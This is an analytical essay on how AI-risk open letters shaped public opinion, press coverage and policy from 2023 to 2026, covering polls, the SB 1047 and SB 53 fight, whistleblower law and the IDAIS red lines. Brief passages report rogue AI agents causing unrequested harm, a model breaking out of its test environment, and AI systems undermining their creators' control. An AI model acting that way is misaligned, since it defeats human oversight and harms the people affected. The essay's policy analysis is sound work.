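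The same organisation also showed how much the answer format matters. In April, when the options were in words, an estimated 66 per cent of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The mean answer was 26 per cent and the median 15, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, and only an estimated 13 per cent of adults put the chance at exactly zero. The June question also covered a longer period than the April ones, which asked about ten and fifty years. The two results do not show that the public became frightened in the seven weeks between them.

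Rethink Priorities asked people in both April and June how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and the answers support this. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27 to 24 per cent, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. In June 68 per cent still worried only a little bit or not at all. The seven weeks between the surveys included the extinction statement, its front-page coverage and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, so these events barely changed how much people worried day to day, whatever their effect on opinions.

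Surveys that mention extinction from AI may plant the idea. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a way to avoid this. The Observatory, a non-profit that wants more public attention to such risks, asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many name AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, just after the pause letter. It then reached 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026.

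The samples are small, at 300 people, so the first increase amounts to about 15 extra respondents. Random variation alone would seldom produce a difference that large, but it could easily produce the rise from 12 to 15 per cent between the surveys before and after the extinction statement. The biggest increases came years after both letters. The Observatory suggests that the latest of these came from faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents. It also warns that some respondents don't take the question seriously.

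Warning about extinction also seems to be a poor way of getting people to act. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This fits the other polls. Most Americans would agree with the statement if asked, but would not keep thinking about it.

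### What the press covered

Both letters got enormous coverage. Struckman and Kupiec, who interviewed signatories of the pause letter, called the reaction "explosive" and thought the expert signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. It is harder to say whether the letters changed what journalists wrote about AI in general.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release by looking for words associated with particular situations, such as warning someone or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warnings became up to three times as common, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. These vague references are what one would expect if newspapers were echoing short statements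 by worried scientists, but the study can't establish what caused the change because its later period includes the letters along with everything else that followed ChatGPT's release.

Journalists had also started worrying about AI before the two letters. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a review of research on how people make sense of AI, cites Fast and Horvitz's study of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

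The largest count of press coverage of AI's dangers suggests that extinction never dominated. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found 16,312 English-language articles in 27 countries, from January 2022 to October 2024, that reported some negative impact of AI. An article could count under several headings.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
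| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,200 articles mentioned existential risk, and seven times as many mentioned societal risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent), which is a little surprising given who had been issuing the warnings.

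The numbers are rough. About three quarters of the articles the researchers selected were unavailable because of paywalls and dead links. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the harms into categories, and when they checked 1,060 examples, they judged about 15 per cent of its answers plainly wrong. Errors at that rate could substantially change the figure for a category as small as 7 per cent, although they couldn't plausibly turn 7 into 50. The researchers also give only one figure for the whole period, so we can't tell whether talk of extinction peaked in June 2023.

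In a smaller but closer study, Bruinsma and colleagues had three academics read every opinion piece about AI they could find in the leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, 74 in all. Eleven were mainly about long-term or existential risk, 31 about present risks, and 32 about neither. All three kinds became more common after ChatGPT's release, but the number of pieces on present risks grew much faster than the number on long-term ones. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, but no computer scientists or politicians wrote any of them.

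On 18 February 2023, a writer in *Göteborgs-Posten* accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the newspaper ran what looks like a reply, whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. One of the study's authors co-wrote it. The argument about extinction and the complaint that it distracts people had both reached a Swedish regional newspaper more than a month before the pause letter, without any help from FLI.

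### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The letters did make that complaint much louder. Four weeks after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how open letters and press attention made an older tension more visible between researchers who work on bias and exploitation and those who work on controlling powerful systems. The first group fears that money, talent and regulators' time will go to the second. Some in the second group deny that this imbalance exists.

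Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific and balanced by sex and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans and repeated the main measures from the other two. Nobody could take part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

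The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

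If extinction crowds out present harms, people who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower. This is how far those headlines moved the average rating:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
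| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests some results will look impressive by chance.

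As expected, the headlines raised fears of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Fears of immediate harm mostly rose too, though only one of the changes is clearly more than noise. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the critics had predicted but which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which is weak support for a theory.

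In every group of the third experiment, participants also rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm and thought AI was less capable of causing it. They were worried about jobs, bias and misinformation before they read anything and were still worried afterward.

I would take this as fairly strong evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, the one about ordinary readers.

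The experiments provide less evidence about legislators and foundations. A participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence can't also go to hiring algorithms. The experiments also took place a year after the letters, so even the control group had lived through months of talk about extinction. Hoes herself was careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the findings as evidence about individuals that leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

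In the institutional version of the distraction argument, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately whether the talk caused these things and whether they distract anyone from present harms. A simpler explanation for the first step is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then raised fears of extinction. But the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that distraction claims are false in general. That seems too quick for institutions with fixed budgets and agendas, where it is better to look at what they did.

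### Officials who quoted the letters

The clearest response to the pause letter was an open letter published on 17 April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. They agreed with the central message of FLI's letter, that powerful AI needed political attention, but distanced themselves from its more alarmist passages. They asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a summit, and promised rules for the general models behind products like ChatGPT. In May, the Parliament's committees voted for rules for these models.

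The letter clearly affected what these politicians said, but whether it affected the law is less certain. EU governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, and after ChatGPT the Parliament could hardly have left it out.

The extinction statement was easier to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read all of it aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, then proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. But the AI Act was already in its final negotiations, and she also offered European start-ups access to supercomputers, which the signatories had not asked for.

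Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said within days of the statement that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that his government was looking very carefully at the matter. On 26 October he quoted the statement in a speech in London. He called the risk unlikely and told listeners not to lose sleep over it, but said the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, notes that by the autumn people had discussed extinction from AI in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and calls these "surprising tables" for the subject.

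### Bletchley and the safety institutes

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement may not have prompted the summit. On 24 May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three signed the statement the following week, so some of the same people were behind both the statement and the summit. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new industry.

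Something seems to have changed his government's mind after March 2023. On 29 March, as the pause letter was making headlines, the government published a white paper in which it promised a light touch and no new regulator. GPT-4 had already been out for two weeks, so its release can't fully explain a summit on losing control of AI. The letters, Hinton's resignation and the companies' lobbying all came in the ten weeks between the white paper and the summit's announcement. It's reasonable to give the letters part of the credit for the summit's subject, and less for the fact that it took place.

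Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control, but it didn't use the word "extinction" or cite either letter. The governments promised to cooperate on identifying risks and backed a scientific report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters, later led the report.

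The summit is also the best evidence for the critics who feared distraction. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with effects on society, such as bias and threats to democracy. The organisers said existing national and international processes could handle the effects on society better. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and others wrote to Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity and complaining that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

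They had some influence elsewhere. On the summit's first day the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a London speech that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him. Ten American foundations announced more than $200 million that day for work largely on AI's present effects on rights, jobs and democracy. Extinction had taken over the summit's agenda, but other concerns still attracted funding.

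The most durable result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. Sunak announced the British one in the speech in which he quoted the extinction statement, and the American government announced its own during the summit. Their staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. FLI had asked for regulators as well as outside experts to examine such systems, but neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, when it talked at least as much about building up British industry as about safety. Sunak's quotation links the institute to the extinction statement, but the government had announced the taskforce's funding before the statement was published.

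### The White House and the companies

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to protect the models from theft, to share information about risks and to develop watermarks for AI-made material.

Outside testing and watermarks were both on FLI's list from March, but many other people had proposed them too, and the researchers who had attacked the pause letter also wanted synthetic media labelled. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those already on sale, with GPT-4 among the examples. This resembles the pause letter's threshold, but GPT-4 was the obvious comparison for anyone writing in 2023. The published text cites neither letter, and Harris had met several of the company heads on 4 May,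 before the extinction statement existed. The commitments came after the letters, but this evidence doesn't show that the letters caused them.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above a certain amount of computation. FLI had proposed using the same measure to decide which training runs to pause. The order also had long sections on discrimination, privacy, workers and consumers, so concern about extinction does not seem to have displaced other issues in Washington. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

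The companies made a stronger promise at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. This was the closest the industry came to the conditional halt FLI had wanted. But each company set its own threshold, and no government could penalise a company for ignoring it.

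### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed one that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The next summit in the Bletchley series took place in Paris in February, and its title no longer included the word "safety". Vice-President J. D. Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

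Within days the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not focus on bias, so people worried about present harms lost more from this change than those worried about catastrophe. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept testing models for national security risks. The White House plan published in July had "Winning the Race" in its title, which was close to what the pause letter had warned against.

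Company leaders also changed their positions. Sam Altman, who had favoured government licences in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The same month, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The White House treated AI safety as a priority for less than 20 months after the extinction statement. Trump's repeal of Biden's order doesn't show that the letters had stopped persuading people. His party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and he won an election in which AI was a minor issue. The repeal took only a signature because little of the American response was law. Most of it consisted of executive orders, which a president can cancel, and voluntary promises, which companies can drop. In Europe, where the rules were in a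 statute, obligations for the makers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that the largest developers must assess.

Americans also remained concerned about AI while their government was removing its safety rules for the technology. The share who named AI unprompted to the Existential Risk Observatory as a possible cause of extinction kept rising. In June 2025, 50 per cent of adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as in August 2023.

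## 2024: letters from company employees and from scientists across borders

The best-known letters of 2023 were mostly calls for the world to pay attention. In 2024 the requests became narrower. Some signatories wanted laws against deepfakes, employees of AI companies wanted certain clauses removed from their contracts, and Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of things no AI system should be able to do. In California, letter-writers also had a bill to support or oppose, which the governor had to sign or veto by a fixed date.

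### What the employees knew

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. That left employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

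Many of those employees had promised to keep quiet. A confidentiality agreement covers what someone learned at work, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it reveals no secrets. OpenAI had tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company.

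Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who thinks her company is rushing a dangerous model to market may have no violation to report.

Seven signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. This pattern fits the fear of retaliation that the letter describes, but it also meant readers had to take almost half the list on trust. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which gave it some of the authority that the anonymous signatures lacked.

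Two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had recently left when the letter appeared. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* notes that the company had announced a new safety committee the week before. Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight* quotes Kokotajlo telling the Washington Post that moving fast and breaking things was "the opposite of what is needed for technology this powerful and this poorly understood". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google DeepMind did not answer TIME's request for comment.

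### Four commitments

The signatories asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money or shares people have already earned.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
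3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Anyone with a copy of a company's employment contract can check whether the company has kept the first commitment. Compliance with the pause letter would have been harder to check because the letter never defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

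The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might decide too quickly that the internal process had failed and publish details that help a competitor or a hacker. To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. That gives companies a good reason to build the channel, but the signatories didn't specify who decides whether it is adequate.

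Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that the signatories wrote about non-disclosure agreements when they should have been warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. He found it "baffling" that they worried about a piece of paper. He argued that they were clever people who would always find other work, and that if they thought the danger was so great, they should speak up and accept the consequences.

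Hammond is right that a reader learns almost nothing new about AI from the letter. The signatories mention the dangers in a sentence and don't describe a single failed test or unsafe release. But confidentiality agreements cover that kind of detail, and Kokotajlo had already taken the risk Hammond recommends. It also seems unwise to depend on employees who are willing to lose a fortune. A reporting system has to work for people who worry about their rent or their visa and may not be certain they're right.

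### What the companies changed

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms and released former employees from them in May 2024, before the letter appeared. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this to media coverage. The letter therefore didn't cause the best-known change, although some of the people involved in the letter had helped bring it about.

Anthropic later added to its safety policy, in October 2024, that it would not use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. These changes come close to the first commitment but meet only part of the second, because the reports went to people inside the company.

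We also can't learn much from written policies about what happens to people who object. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case because outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a dismissal like this is retaliation. Later in 2026, employees again wrote publicly, giving more serious warnings.

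### The letters about SB 1047

By the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have put part of *A Right to Warn* into law. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) explains that developers would have been liable for disasters their models caused if they hadn't put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory of the employees' letter, supported the bill, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was a co-sponsor.

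In August, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the employees without charge, wrote to California's leaders urging them to pass the state's AI bill, SB 1047. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had backed it. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians sent a letter two weeks later, according to Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' own tally of support, which also includes more than 70 academics, several unions, and over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September.

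The opponents had fewer celebrities but plenty of organisations. They made several different arguments:

- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls the requirements premature and says they would duplicate federal efforts.
- NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objects that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", and that no amendment could fix this.
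- R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter from eight groups, complains that some of the duties went further than the European Union's AI Act. It adds that lawmakers had cut CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, to a feasibility study.
- Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democrats who represented California in Congress thought technology experts hadn't informed the bill, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

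The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, also asked for a veto. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor opposed the bill too.

OpenAI opposed it too, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement 15 months earlier. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

NetChoice's argument is the most interesting of these. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses, so it may seem fairer to punish the person who misuses it. That works well for fraud or fake images, but badly for a disaster too large for any later punishment to make up for. It also doesn't cover a system that does harm nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The Chamber's argument has held up less well, because much of the federal effort it said SB 1047 would duplicate was President Biden's executive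 order, which President Trump revoked five months later.

Anthropic's letter had the clearest effect on the bill's text. In July 2024 the company told Wiener it would support the bill if he changed it. In August he dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, among other changes. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August.

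### The veto and what SB 53 kept

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to take account of where people used a system and whether it made critical decisions.

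He didn't fully side with either set of letters. He agreed with the supporters that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected leaving the matter to Washington. But his interest in how people used AI was close to NetChoice's complaint. It's impossible to tell from this which letters mattered to him, or whether the size of California's AI industry mattered more than any of them. But the case shows that a long list of eminent supporters could not outweigh the opposition of an industry and senior members of the governor's own party.

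Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One was Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. Another, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed an international statement on AI safety in Venice that month. The group's report in June 2025 favoured transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

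| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care against disasters | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| Penalties | State could sue over a disaster or an imminent threat of one | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Shutting down models | Developers had to be able to do it | Dropped |
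| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees whose work involves serious safety risks |

SB 53 also kept the plan for CalCompute. It mainly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing, whereas SB 1047 would have held them responsible for the results. SB 53 is therefore a much weaker law, but it does address the problem the employees described in June 2024, that outsiders knew too little.

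### Whistleblower law in late 2026

The protection SB 53 gives employees is narrower than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem may not be covered. The law protects only reports that a company has broken SB 53 and warnings about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But the largest developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company, which makes part of the employees' second request a legal duty.

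The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This is almost exactly the protection the employees said existing whistleblower rules lacked. Federal law has used the same standard for decades, but only for government employees.

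Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether the company could have fired her for it under current law.

The bill has support from both parties, and 22 organisations wrote to the responsible committee's chairman to back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending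 on 5 November.

Other negotiations in Congress could help or hurt California's rules. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators were discussing requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and having government auditors test their products. This would revive the central idea of SB 1047 nationwide. But the draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

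### Chinese and Western scientists

A state law or an American whistleblower act doesn't regulate AI development in China. Opponents of restrictions often argue that China would keep developing AI anyway, and a letter signed only by Americans and Europeans can't rebut that argument.

Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Scientists and policy experts meet for a few days and write a statement together before signing it, whereas most signatories of the usual open letter receive a finished text. Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind "track II" diplomacy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes them as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so this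 isn't a disinterested opinion.

At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, the participants kept to general principles. In their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes from "malicious or careless actors" and to "rein in reckless competition".

### The red lines of Beijing

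The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, was far more definite. A red line is something to be forbidden whatever its benefits, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five. They would rule out any AI system that:

- can make copies of itself, or build a better version, unless people expressly agree and take part;
- takes actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
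- substantially helps anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories asked governments to immediately require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The signatories also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

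Several of the red lines forbid an ability, whether or not the system has ever used it, so laboratory tests can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But this standard is very demanding, because a system that can find security flaws to fix them can usually also find them to attack. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" leave much open to interpretation. A company can also have its AI do much of the work of building its successor without crossing the first line, as long as a manager approves.

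The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The signatories included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. At a private meeting on the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's own account, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but this did not commit their government to anything.

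### Venice, Shanghai and London

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists considered how to respond when an AI system crosses a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would work through an international body to agree on registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that trigger a planned response.

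The signatories also wanted developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case before release, meaning a detailed argument, open to independent audit, that would convince other scientists the system is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries must provide similar arguments. Finally, the signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, which might let one state check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets, for instance through special features built into chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, reported the Venice text as an open letter to the world's governments.

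The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on deception. Its signatories said that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems that are safe by design. That autumn, a much larger group took up the idea of red lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

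By the fifth dialogue, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the scientists were concerned with the next twelve months. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement. The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and thought that some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Among other things, they asked governments to:

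- protect critical systems such as hospitals and power grids;
- build their own capacity to test advanced models for dangerous abilities;
- agree with developers on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and make them legally binding;
- require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Two years earlier in Beijing, the scientists had proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In London they wrote that advanced systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and they mostly asked developers to control who could use those systems. This request is more practical than the Beijing proposal but weaker, and the need for it suggests that nobody had enforced the original limit.

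### Whether any government adopted the proposals

No government has adopted any of the five statements as a whole. Some have taken steps that resemble parts of them, usually for their own reasons. When the scientists in Beijing asked for registration, Biden's order already required developers to report their largest training runs, and the EU had already negotiated a similar rule for its AI Act. The global body, the audits tied to market access and the spending of a third of research budgets on safety remain proposals. The World Economic Forum (2025) and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), have cited the Beijing text, but neither can make it binding.

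The connection is closest in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the leaders of the country's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. All three had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control and for "early warning and emergency response systems", similar to what the scientists had requested in Venice. Two months later, China's main AI standards body listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models.

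MIRI, the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international halt and collected these statements to show that China might cooperate, so it had little reason to include discouraging ones. MIRI also traces the signals back to 2017, six years before the first dialogue. The Chinese scientists may have influenced their government, or the government may have let them take part because it already held similar views.

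In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which was the clearest red line between the two countries. It was not one of the five red lines from Beijing, and it was much easier to agree to, since neither country was likely to want a machine deciding when to launch. A limit on training large models would make both countries give up something they do want, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. The verification research that the scientists requested in Venice is meant to provide one.

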